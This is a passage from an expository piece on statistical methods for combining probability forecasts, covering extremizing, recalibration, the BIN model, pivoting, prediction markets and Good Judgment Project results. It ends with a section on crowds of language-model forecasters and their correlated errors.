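| 5 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 10 | 0.999 |

Always using a factor of 2 gives 0.80 in every row, which is too high if everyone saw the same flip and too low if they saw five or ten different flips.

Real evidence overlaps in more complicated ways, but the same principle applies. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to increase with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and to decrease when forecasters collaborate, use the same sources or face a harder problem. In their model, which has no bias or noise, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve a probit average than to harm it whenever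 people use different evidence. But the ideal multiplier for any one question can be any number, including a negative one.

Extremizing can also correct the pull toward one half that comes from averaging probabilities. In the earlier example of a large crowd with noisy forecasts, the simple average was 0.88 when the right answer was 0.95. Multiplying that average by √2 on the probit scale gives 0.95. A simple average therefore needs more extremizing than a probit average of the same forecasts. Extremizing either average doesn't remove noise, and it magnifies any random error left in it.

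Extremizing does the most harm to a crowd that is already overconfident. Suppose events happen only 65% of the time when the average forecast is 0.80. Extremizing by a factor of 2 turns 0.80 into 0.94, which raises the squared gap between forecast and frequency from 0.02 to 0.08. A factor of about 0.45 would instead move the forecast toward one half, to the correct value of 0.65. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this anti-extremizing.

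The formula can even move a forecast in the wrong direction if the base rate is far from one half. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30. The forecasters evidently have some evidence of rain, so their combined forecast should be higher than 0.30. But a factor of 2 in the formula above lowers it to 0.16. Measuring the log odds from those of the base rate fixes this:

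log odds of the result = log odds of base rate + a × (average log odds − log odds of base rate).

The same factor now gives 0.42. Someone still has to choose both the factor and the base rate. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* expresses scepticism about extremizing partly because a factor tuned to one set of questions may not suit the next.

### Learning from past questions

Recalibration replaces these guesses with numbers learned from past outcomes. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues use the formula

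recalibrated forecast = Φ(c + d × P̄),

where P̄ is the average forecast on the probit scale. The number c shifts every forecast up or down, and d makes forecasts more extreme if it is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1. With c = −0.2 and d = 1.5, for example, an average of 0.30 becomes 0.16, 0.50 becomes 0.42, and 0.70 becomes 0.72.

This formula can extremize or anti-extremize the average, relative to one half or any other base rate. It can also correct a shared bias, which extremizing is not designed to do. Under the BIN model, a shifted and rescaled probit average is the best possible forecast from an exchangeable crowd, so recalibration can in principle improve all three components (bias, information and noise).

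Recalibration fails when the new questions or forecasters differ from the old ones. If a crowd overestimates change, and "yes" has always meant change, recalibration will produce a negative c. If "yes" on the next question means that the status quo continues, the same c will make the bias worse. Similarly, a value of d estimated from people working alone will be too high once they start sharing their evidence.

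Performance weighting uses past results to decide whose forecasts count most. Satopää and colleagues give each forecaster a weight proportional to

(accuracy)^x × (updating)^y.

Accuracy is 1 minus the forecaster's average Brier score on past questions, and newcomers get 0.75, the accuracy of someone who always forecasts 0.5. Updating is the number of times the forecaster has revised their forecast on the current question, divided by the highest such number in the crowd. The exponents x and y lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same weight if both are 0. The researchers learn both exponents from past questions.

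How often forecasters update can affect their weights much more than their accuracy does. In the previous section, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08 and untrained individuals 0.19. Their accuracies are therefore 0.92 and 0.81, so a typical superforecaster would get at most 14% more weight for accuracy than a typical untrained individual. A forecaster who updates four times as often as another can get four times the weight.

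Updating is rewarded because it takes effort, and people who make that effort probably follow the news and correct their mistakes. *Wanted*, an essay on the forecasting system DAGGRE, similarly reports that the most helpful contributions were more recent, more extreme and more confident, and came from people who contributed more often. Most of the value came from a few dozen of the thousands of participants.

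Weighting could improve all three components, because a good record may reflect low bias, low noise or better information. But it can also give more weight to people who were lucky or who revise their forecasts in response to irrelevant news. Unequal weights also cancel less noise. If two equally noisy forecasters with independent errors get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their average is only as good as an equal average of about 1.5 such forecasters.

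Satopää and colleagues also try dropping older forecasts. They keep only the most recent fraction of the forecasts, and at least three, and learn the best fraction from past questions. This should increase information, because recent forecasts can reflect more news. If there has been no news, dropping the older forecasts only removes some that would have helped to cancel noise.

### Inferring noise from disagreement

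Supervised methods can't help with a one-off question that has no comparable history. Satopää designed the regularized Bayesian aggregator for such questions (*Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*). It estimates how much of the disagreement in a single set of forecasts comes from noise and how much comes from forecasters having different evidence.

We can't settle this completely from the forecasts, but the BIN model limits how much forecasters without noise can disagree. In a large crowd, the variance of the forecasts around their mean on the probit scale is (γ + δ − ρ)/(1 − γ), where γ is information, δ is noise and ρ is the covariance between two forecasters' signals. As explained in the previous section, ρ must be at least γ². Without noise, the variance is therefore at most (γ − γ²)/(1 − γ), which equals γ and can't exceed 1.

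Suppose half of a large crowd says 0.05 and the other half says 0.95. On the probit scale these forecasts are −1.645 and 1.645, and their variance is 2.7. Differences in evidence can explain at most 1 of that variance, so at least 1.7 must be noise. If the two halves say 0.30 and 0.70 instead, the variance is less than 0.3, and it could come from noise, differences in evidence or both. The aggregator weights every possible split between noise and evidence by how well it explains the forecasts.

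It also needs a common prior, the probability forecasters would give based only on the evidence they share. In the rain example, an average of 0.30 suggests private evidence for rain if the prior is 0.20, but against it if the prior is 0.50. The aggregator typically moves the probit average away from the prior, so a wrong prior can shift the forecast in the wrong direction.

Members of the Good Judgment Project did not routinely report a prior, so Satopää and colleagues used 0.5 for every question. They got very similar results when they instead used the average forecast from the question's third day, when people had gathered little evidence of their own. A prior of 0.5 helps to explain how the aggregator can reduce bias even though its model has no term for bias. Most of the questions asked about unlikely changes, whose probability forecasters tended to overestimate, and moving low forecasts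 away from 0.5 lowers them further.

The aggregator always assumes that forecasters have some different evidence and that larger crowds know more in total. These assumptions are wrong when forecasters have already shared what they know in discussion. Most of their remaining disagreement is then noise, but the aggregator treats some of it as information and extremizes too much. It still reduces noise overall, but less than simpler averages do. In crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, the aggregator was less accurate than the probit average.

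### Asking forecasters what others will say

Another way to find out what information forecasters share is to ask each of them to predict the others' average forecast. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll propose a method called pivoting, which is based on these predictions.

In the earlier example, ten analysts gave equal weight to a public figure of $1.00 and their own private estimates, which averaged $1.20, so their forecasts averaged $1.10. To predict the others' average forecast, each analyst can reason that the others also saw the public $1.00 and that their private estimates are probably centred on the true figure. The analyst's best guess of the true figure is their own forecast, so they predict an average halfway between $1.00 and that forecast. The ten predictions average $1.05.

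Predictions of other people's forecasts lean more heavily on public information than the forecasts themselves do. The gap between $1.05 and $1.10 therefore shows which way the private evidence points, and pivoting moves the average further in that direction:

pivoted forecast = average forecast + k × (average forecast − average prediction of others).

For a large crowd, the best k is 1 divided by the product of the share of people with private information and the weight they give it. Here it is 1/(1 × 0.5) = 2. An outsider doesn't know these numbers, so Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" uses k = 1, the lowest value that can be right, which gives $1.15. Rilling proposes k = 2, which gives $1.20, and proves that in this model it is the largest value that never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the simple average. The pooled answer for only ten analysts was $1.18.

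The minimal pivot was one of the corrections that reduced the typical error by almost a third in the part of Palley and Soll's coin experiment where everyone had private flips. In another part, where only some people had private flips, the error fell from 12.8 percentage points to 10.7 with the minimal pivot and to 9.4 with Rilling's version. Rilling also analysed forecasts of college basketball games from two rounds of a tournament, where the gains were smaller. The errors he found correspond to a fall in the Brier score from 0.190 to 0.179 in one round and from 0.188 to 0.186 in the other.

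Unlike extremizing, pivoting can move a forecast toward 50%. In the results reported in the online companion to Palley and Soll's article, pivoting helped most with coins whose true chance of heads was close to 50%. It helped less with very biased coins, where extremizing would be expected to help most. Participants' answers leaned toward 50%, perhaps because they began the experiment believing that coins are fair.

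Pivoting depends on people being able to predict one another's forecasts. If they do this badly, the gap between the two averages partly reflects their mistakes, which k multiplies. Pivoting also does little to correct an error in evidence that all the experts share. When the better-informed participants all saw the same extra flips, the minimal pivot reduced the error only from 9.3 to 8.5.

Other methods use the same two answers differently. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, compares the share of forecasts that are above the average forecast with the share of predictions of others' forecasts that are above it. If 40% of the forecasts but 70% of the predictions are above it, this suggests that the average is too high, so his method uses the forecast at the 30th percentile instead. Peker found that the method worked best in moderate to large groups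 whose members disagreed a lot. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* uses predictions of others' forecasts to give forecasters different weights.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method for questions with a fixed set of answers: choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Its main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg.

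Suppose 60% of people say yes to a question when the right answer is no, and 90% say yes when the right answer is yes. People know these figures but not which answer is right, so on average they predict a share of yes votes between 60% and 90%. If the right answer is no, only 60% vote yes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct even though it loses the vote. In the real data, people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

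Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes, which left less room for a surprising result.

The art prices show how voting can give a shared assumption too much influence. An art professional shown a $100,000 work had about a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts this knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

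These results concern facts that somebody could already know, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting. The method chooses an answer without giving it a probability, and it will choose the wrong one if the available evidence is misleading. People can also manipulate it by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to a rule that rewards honest answers.

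### Watching how people take advice

People may also reveal how much they know when they respond to advice. Zhang's *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* uses a procedure in which people make an estimate, see the group's average and then revise. Someone who starts at 40, sees an average of 60 and moves to 44 has gone a fifth of the way, so the weight on advice is 0.2. Someone who sees the same average and moves from 80 to 70 has gone halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

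Zhang's model assumes that better-informed people realise that many others are biased, and so give the group's average less weight. The algorithm doesn't need anyone's past record. It sorts the initial estimates into clusters and finds the cluster whose members revised their estimates least. If the people near 40 moved less than the people near 80, it treats the cluster near 40 as better informed. This should mainly reduce bias, because the aggregate can leave out a group of people who share the same error.

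The algorithm can choose the wrong cluster if well-informed people conform too readily or don't realise that others are biased, or if badly informed people are stubborn. The clusters also need to be far enough apart. Zhang's rule of thumb is that their centres should differ by more than about two standard deviations of the estimates within a cluster. Many sets of probability forecasts won't meet this condition.

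### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of 0.60. Someone with private evidence that the chance is 0.75 can expect to make 15 cents on each contract bought at that price. Their buying pushes the price up, so one person's evidence can have much more influence than it would in a simple average.

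Trading can correct known errors in the same way. If contracts priced at 30 cents pay out only 20% of the time, a trader can sell them for an average profit of 10 cents each, and this selling lowers the price. In theory, a market can reduce bias and noise and bring in information without anyone estimating these components.

For this to work, a market needs liquidity, meaning that people can trade a reasonable amount without moving the price very far. If nobody will sell at close to 60 cents, the informed trader can't profit and the price won't reflect what they know. One solution is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises its price as people buy. In a well-known version by the economist Robin Hanson, raising the price from p to q costs

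b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where the market's sponsor chooses b, the amount of liquidity. With b = $1,000, a trader who moves the price from 0.60 to 0.75 buys 693 contracts for $470. If the true chance is 0.75, these contracts are worth $520 on average, for a profit of about $50. With b = $10, the same move costs $4.70 and earns an expected 50 cents. That is little reward for research, and anybody with $5 can move the price by 15 points for a bad reason. More liquidity costs the sponsor more, since the most they can lose on a market that opens at 0.50 is 0.69b, or $693 in the first case and $7 in the second.

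Even a liquid market can't correct an error that none of its traders recognise. If every trader overrates favourites, nobody will bet against them. Informed traders may also run out of money, or stop buying because they don't want to risk more, before the price reaches their estimate. And as Prelec and colleagues point out, markets need questions with verifiable answers, so they can't be used to assess claims about what would have happened under a different policy.

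## What the geopolitical forecasting tournaments showed

Satopää and colleagues tested several of these aggregators on the same forecasts and used the BIN model to work out why each one improved accuracy. They circulated *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* as a working paper in 2021 and published it in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2023. The detailed results below come from the working paper, and the published abstract has the same conclusions.

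### Questions, groups and aggregators

The forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project's four years of tournaments, between 2011 and 2015. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) count 482 questions from those years with known outcomes. Satopää and colleagues kept the yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, with "yes" always meaning a change from the status quo.

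Forecasters could revise their answers while a question was open. If someone didn't, the researchers assumed their opinion had not changed and carried the old forecast forward. A crowd's forecasts on a given day can therefore include some that are weeks old.

The groups are the same as in the 2021 study: individuals and teams, each with and without probability training, and superforecasters.

The researchers choose a time, such as 30 days before each question resolved, and calculate the aggregator's forecast for every question at that time, which gives a set of forecasts like one person's record. They then fit the BIN model to two groups at once, the individual forecasters and a group whose only member is the aggregator. The difference between the two groups' expected Brier scores is the gain from aggregation, and Shapley values divide it among bias, information and noise.

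The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own errors. Because an average has no beliefs, this assumption is only a convention when the model is applied to one. The method also requires adding a little artificial noise to every forecast. Satopää and colleagues report that this doesn't noticeably affect the results, because the individuals and the aggregator get the same amount and it cancels in the comparison. This holds for the noise levels but not exactly for the Brier scores. For the simulated forecasters described earlier, the model's equations imply that the extra noise raises one person's score by 0.002 and the score of a ten-person probit average by 0.005. The gain from averaging would then look about 0.004 smaller than it is, which is a small error compared with the effects in the study.

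### The result for untrained individuals

Thirty days before resolution, averaging the untrained individuals' probabilities reduced noise, which improved their expected Brier score by about 0.07. The average also had more bias and less information than the individuals, which together worsened the score by about 0.02, leaving a net gain of about 0.05. Untrained individuals scored around 0.2 thirty days out in the 2021 study, so averaging removed roughly a quarter of their error.

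The simple average helped only by reducing noise, as Satopää and colleagues' summary implies. It made bias and information worse, which cancelled more than a quarter of the benefit, so the strong claim that averaging leaves both unchanged is false for the simple average.

The table shows the direction of each aggregator's effects on the forecasts of untrained individuals.

| Aggregator | Bias | Information | Noise |
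|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Higher, mainly at long range | Lower, mainly at short range | Lower |
| Trimmed mean and median | Slightly higher | Lower at short range | Lower |
| Probit average | About the same | About the same | Lower |
| Regularized Bayesian aggregator | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Prediction market | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Recalibrated probit average | Lower | Higher | Lower |

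Compression of the probability scale can explain both the bias that the simple average adds and the information it loses. The 2021 estimates for untrained individuals were 0.36 for bias, 0.32 for information and 1.02 for noise. If 20% of the events happen, and everyone in a very large crowd has the same evidence but makes independent errors, the model's equations give the simple average a bias of 0.51 and information of 0.22, while the probit average keeps the original 0.36 and 0.32. The expected Brier scores are 0.245 for one person, 0.162 for the simple average and 0.147 for the probit average. The added bias and lost information therefore need not reflect anything that the forecasters believed or failed to share.

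The equations predict the probit average's clean result for data that fit the model. If the forecasters' evidence had differed enough to make the average's noise negative, the fitted model would probably have shown a loss of information, but it showed very little. This suggests that members of these crowds shared a good deal of their evidence, their errors or both.

The 0.07 could not have been derived from arithmetic alone. It shows that untrained forecasters' judgments contained a lot of variation that averaging could remove. Some of that variation may have come from forecasters having different evidence rather than from random error.

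### Trimming the extremes

Heavy trimming of the highest and lowest probabilities before averaging removed nearly all of the added bias. Winsorizing, which replaces extreme forecasts with less extreme ones instead of dropping them, had much the same effect. But on the probit scale, heavy trimming made the bias slightly worse. This is the expected result if compression is the main problem, because the probit scale has no compression for trimming to correct.

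Economic forecasts provide a rough check. Forecasts of growth and inflation aren't compressed against a fixed upper limit, as probabilities near 1 are, so the median should have less of an advantage over the mean. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found that the median was more accurate than the mean in only 50.4% of their forecasting contests, though it beat every participant in 2.6% of them, compared with 1.5% for the mean.

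Neither trimming nor Winsorizing made much difference for superforecasters. Satopää and colleagues point out that someone with a single set of forecasts has no principled way to choose how much to trim, and they recommend the plain probit average instead. They trimmed 10% in the rest of their comparisons.

### Larger crowds, and crowds that talk

To see how much the number of forecasters matters, the researchers drew 250 random crowds of each size, from 5 people to 75, and averaged the results. Larger crowds of untrained individuals were slightly more accurate, mostly because of better noise reduction, but the simple average was still biased.

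This result follows almost directly from arithmetic. Averaging five forecasts provides 80% of the maximum gain from averaging, so if an unlimited crowd gains 0.05, a crowd of five gains 0.04.

The regularized Bayesian aggregator benefited more from extra people, because it moves the probit average further from its prior as the crowd grows. This is not mathematically guaranteed to help. It helped either because the aggregator's assumption that larger crowds know more was roughly right for people who worked alone, or because their averages were too close to one half for other reasons. With five forecasts, the aggregator was about as accurate as the probit average, though it reached that accuracy by improving all three components.

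Satopää and colleagues also varied how much the members had talked to one another. They formed crowds of ten by mixing people from one team with people who worked alone, again with 250 crowds for each mixture. As the share of people who worked alone rose, the probit average and the Bayesian aggregator did increasingly better than the other averages, which added more bias. People who work alone disagree more, and this pulls those averages more strongly toward one half.

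When the crowd included more teammates, noise reduction mattered less, and the Bayesian aggregator lost its advantage over the probit average. The researchers attribute this to teammates making less noisy forecasts to begin with. But teammates have also shared their evidence, which leaves averaging with less information to combine, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Near and distant events

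Long before events resolved, the simple average's main fault was that it added bias. Closer to resolution, a loss of information became visible, which was largest for the simple average, smaller for the trimmed mean and the median, and close to zero for the probit average.

The Bayesian aggregator was the most successful of the statistical methods that need no past outcomes, and about half of its improvement came from reducing noise. For long-range forecasts, most of the rest came from reducing bias, while combining information contributed more for short-range forecasts.

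Satopää and colleagues attribute the change to how news arrives. When the Syrian civil war began in 2011, few people had inside information about how it would end, so an aggregator had little private knowledge to combine. As a question nears resolution, more news appears and attentive forecasters learn things that others haven't noticed.

The explanation is reasonable, but carrying old forecasts forward could also contribute. Someone who answered in March and never updated will appear in May to have different evidence from those who did. Some of the dispersed information near resolution may therefore be public news that many forecasters have not yet used. If so, reminding them to update might help as much as a sophisticated aggregator.

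The advice is also harder to follow than it sounds, because the study counts time back from the day a question resolved. Forecasters know the deadline in advance, but a question can resolve earlier if the event happens, so they can't be sure when only 30 days remain.

The Bayesian results also depend on the default prior of 0.5, which helped reduce bias because most of the events were unlikely. On questions whose correct answers were spread evenly around one half, there would be little overall bias to correct by moving forecasts away from 0.5. Satopää and colleagues suspect that forecasters' real priors would improve the results further, but could not test this. In crowds of fewer than about 20 people whose forecasts are very noisy, the aggregator may pull the average toward the prior instead of extremizing it.

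### Superforecasters

Averaging worked especially well for superforecasters. Methods that need no past outcomes showed only small differences, which were not statistically significant. Even methods that learn from past questions did no better than averaging, except shortly before resolution.

Satopää and colleagues infer that most of the disagreement among superforecasters was noise. They consider whether some superforecasters kept useful information to themselves to win, and conclude that very little was held back. They also suggest that these forecasters may have been close to the limit of what anyone could know about the questions.

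The tie could have other explanations. Individual superforecasters had an average Brier score of about 0.08, which left little room for one aggregator to outperform another, and a small real difference would be hard to detect. Superforecasters also worked in teams. The experiment with mixed crowds showed that teamwork alone reduces the advantage of elaborate aggregators, so equally skilled forecasters working independently might give a different result.

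### The second-year markets

In the tournament's second year, the project ran two prediction markets that can be compared with individuals who worked under similar conditions. Traders in only one of the markets received training in how to make profits and avoid common errors. Both markets were continuous double auctions, in which people trade with one another instead of with an automated market maker.

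The markets improved all three components and reduced the expected Brier score more than any other aggregator that needed no past outcomes. They were strongest on information. The findings on bias are less consistent. In the working paper's results section, markets reduce bias noticeably more than the Bayesian aggregator does, but in its discussion, statistical methods are slightly better at reducing both bias and noise. The conclusion about information is safer because it is the same in both passages.

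It rests on few questions. Atanasov and colleagues counted 114 questions with known outcomes in the second year, and the restriction to short yes-or-no questions can only have lowered that number. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates vary more from one time horizon to the next than those based on all four years.

Traders in a market can also see the current price and respond to it, while the individuals in the comparison group worked alone. The average includes old forecasts, whereas the market price reflects the latest trade. Some of the market's extra information may therefore come from communication and more recent forecasts, which an organiser could also provide without a market.

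### Learning from other questions

Satopää and colleagues then tested three supervised improvements to the probit average: dropping older forecasts, weighting people by their record and activity, and recalibrating the result. They tried every combination, for a total of seven aggregators. To test each aggregator, they set aside one question, estimated the aggregator's settings from the others, and forecast the one they had set aside.

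Recalibration alone, with two learned parameters, did at least about as well as the fuller combinations, which need up to five. The fuller combinations gained a little extra information. Dropping old forecasts and weighting forecasters could also reduce bias and add information, but only to a limited extent, because a weighted average always stays within the range of the forecasts it combines.

When the researchers combined all three methods, recalibration produced almost all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information. Dropping old forecasts and weighting people each accounted for about half of the noise reduction.

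For long-range forecasts, however, recalibration sometimes added noise. The problem was worst for untrained teams, perhaps because they had the least data. Satopää and colleagues suspect overfitting, which means fitting a method to chance patterns in past questions that won't recur. For example, if several unlikely events occurred in a small sample, recalibration based on that sample might raise forecasts that were already correct. The researchers suggest a statistical penalty to keep the adjustments small, but leave it to future work.

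Their test was easier for supervised methods than real forecasting would be. They set aside one question at a time, so the settings for a question from 2012 could depend on outcomes from 2014. Someone forecasting in 2012 would have had far fewer outcomes to learn from and more trouble with overfitting.

Another limitation of the test is that its formula gives only slightly more weight to an accurate person than to an average one. In the version that Atanasov and colleagues used for ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. The weak results for performance weights in the 2023 study may therefore be little evidence about weights that favor accurate people more strongly. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a more encouraging result from 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. The crowd was more accurate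 when its weights reflected how much each person had contributed to the group's past performance than when everyone counted equally.

### Markets against polls

Researchers also used the tournament to compare markets directly with "prediction polls", in which people state probabilities and a formula combines them. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and his co-authors randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other and followed 261 events over two seasons. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the market when the researchers dropped older forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time. The comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists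 Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

These results fit the 2023 study, in which markets were also better than simple averaging. But they show that a market can be better than a simple average without being better than every poll. The winning polls had both teamwork and a better formula, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

The type of market also affects accuracy. In the tournament's third year, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to a double auction or to a market with an automated market maker. Over 147 questions, the automated market's Brier score was 14% lower. The double auction did worst on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened. Because the 2023 study used double auctions, its results may understate how accurate a well-designed market can be.

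In the fourth year, Atanasov and colleagues compared automated markets with team polls, using both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. The table shows the Brier scores for 136 questions, converted to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Forecasters | Simple average of team polls | Team polls with the full formula | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.087 |

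The full formula's settings came from the first three years only, so this was a fairer test of supervised aggregation than setting aside one question at a time. The formula lowered the error by 11% for ordinary forecasters and 6% for superforecasters. The difference between polls and markets was not statistically significant.

Choosing better forecasters mattered more than choosing a better formula. A simple average of 139 superforecasters' predictions beat the full formula applied to 430 ordinary forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues also drew pairs of superforecaster teams at random, with 24 to 28 people in each pair, and all ten pairs beat that result too.

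The superforecasters' crowds had an advantage only because they discriminated better between events that happened and events that didn't. Their calibration was no better. This is consistent with the 2021 finding that superforecasters stood out mainly for their low noise, because lower noise also improves discrimination. But aggregating hundreds of people's forecasts removes most of the independent noise, so the advantage that remains probably reflects better information or fewer shared errors.

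The prices in the superforecasters' market also became more accurate when extremized. Using the factor that had worked best in the previous year lowered their Brier score by 7%, so informed traders had apparently not moved the prices far enough. The comparison between the two elite groups is less reliable than the other comparisons, because many superforecasters chose between the poll and the market, and most of the rest stayed with the system they already knew.

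### Evidence from other places

All these results come from one project. Its volunteers also supplied the data for the original BIN estimates and for the first comparison of the Bayesian aggregator with simpler ones, so agreement between these studies is not independent confirmation.

The questions were also unusual. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that the tournament's organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The probability scale is most compressed outside that range, so a simple average could add more bias for rare disasters or near-certain events than it did in the tournament. It might add almost none in a field where outcomes split more evenly.

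There seems to be no comparable study of another human tournament, although the project's data are public and the software for fitting the model is on CRAN. Turtel and colleagues used the model for a different question, comparing ways of training language models. Other writers mostly repeat the finding. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023), for example, gives the weak form of the claim. It also defines noise as the variance of the estimates minus the variance of the truth, whereas the BIN model subtracts the covariance. Under the notes' definition, the coin-game forecaster who correctly used the first toss would have negative noise, so even works that agree on the conclusion may use "noise" to mean different quantities.

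Studies in other fields compare accuracy without dividing it into components. *Prediction Without Markets* finds that, across several thousand sports and film events, all reasonable methods performed about equally well. The Las Vegas betting market for professional American football was only 1% more accurate than a poll of fans, and 3% more accurate than a statistical model with three parameters. Football fans all see much the same statistics and betting odds, so there may be little private information for a market to combine. There is more on geopolitical questions, which would explain why the choice of aggregator mattered more there.

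*Kairosis* (2024) proposes a method that detects shifts in a crowd's forecasts over time and adapts to them. On some questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the method moved the aggregate quickly toward the right answer. On others, the crowd overreacted to events that provided no new information, and the method moved the aggregate in the wrong direction. The forecasters were all drawing on parts of the same inconclusive evidence, so no way of combining their forecasts could supply the missing information.

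## Crowds of language models as a test

Human forecasters who disagree have usually made different mistakes and also seen different evidence, so it is hard to tell whether averaging their forecasts cancels errors or combines evidence. The two are easier to separate with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher can give one model the same question and background information several times. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, so most of the variation is noise. A researcher can also ask models from several companies, but these have learned from much of the same text, so they may share errors that averaging can't cancel.

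The separation isn't perfect, because one answer may emphasize a consideration that the next one omits. If the model searches the web before answering, it may also find different articles each time.

### One model, five answers

Turtel, Satopää, Tetlock and colleagues trained the model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events. They made five versions, rewarding each with a different scoring rule, and tested them and the original model on 965 new questions. One question was whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff in February 2026. Each question came with a fixed set of news summaries, and every version answered it five times.

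The table compares single forecasts with the median of five. AUC is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Reward used in training | Brier score, single → median | AUC, single → median | Calibration error, single → median |
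|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 → 0.1788 | 0.725 → 0.742 | 0.110 → 0.107 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 → 0.1627 | 0.741 → 0.752 | 0.043 → 0.047 |
| Brier | 0.1648 → 0.1610 | 0.751 → 0.771 | 0.057 → 0.060 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 → 0.1648 | 0.735 → 0.747 | 0.054 → 0.059 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 → 0.1645 | 0.737 → 0.749 | 0.045 → 0.046 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 → 0.1701 | 0.737 → 0.749 | 0.095 → 0.096 |

The median improved the Brier score and AUC in all six cases and hardly changed calibration. This is consistent with noise reduction, but extra information would also raise AUC.

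Taking the median of five answers from the model lowers its Brier score by only 1.6% to 3.9%. If a median of five behaves roughly like a mean of five, it provides 80% of the benefit of unlimited repetition, which would therefore remove only 2% to 5% of the error. Most of this model's error is therefore the same every time it answers. Averaging untrained people in the geopolitical tournaments removed roughly a quarter of their error.

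Turtel and colleagues also fitted the BIN model, but their figures don't show how taking the median changed bias, information or noise. They report each trained version's improvement over the untrained model, comparing single forecasts with single forecasts and medians with medians. For the version trained on the logarithmic score, lower noise improved the expected score by 2.6% with single forecasts and 1.3% with medians. The gain may have been smaller with medians because taking the median removed noise from both versions, but the figures don't show how much it removed from either. Measuring the median's effect would require comparing one version's single forecasts with its own medians, as Satopää and colleagues did with people's forecasts and their averages.

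One result suggests that the BIN model's "noise" includes more than random variation between answers. The BIN model estimates that the Beta(8,8) version is noisier than the untrained model, yet taking the median of five answers lowered the Beta(8,8) version's Brier score by only 0.003, compared with 0.007 for the untrained model. Some of the Beta(8,8) version's estimated noise is probably the same in all five answers, as consistent overconfidence would be.

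### Different models, similar errors

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of a crowd of different models in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*. They asked twelve models, three times each, to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They did this before anyone knew the outcomes, and used the median as the crowd's forecast. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters, although 31 questions are too few to show that the two crowds were equally good.

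The models in the preprint *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) leaned toward "yes". Their mean forecast was significantly above 50%, even though the outcomes split almost evenly. Noise that pulls probabilities toward 50% can't explain this, because it would have left the mean near 50%. Schoenegger and colleagues compare the lean to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with survey questions regardless of their content.

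Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured shared error directly. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 0.07 for Claude, 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Gemini. By the formula for equivalent independent judges, three forecasters with this correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro puts the number at about 1.3.)

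Some of the 0.77 correlation would arise even if the models didn't make the same mistakes, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error contains the same unpredictable outcome. In the coin game, the two forecasters who see different tosses share no evidence and make no mistakes, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If two forecasters know nothing and always say 0.25, their errors have a correlation of 1.

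Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But the errors of the professional economists discussed earlier correlated at about 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for growth, so the models are not unusual among forecasters who rely on similar information.

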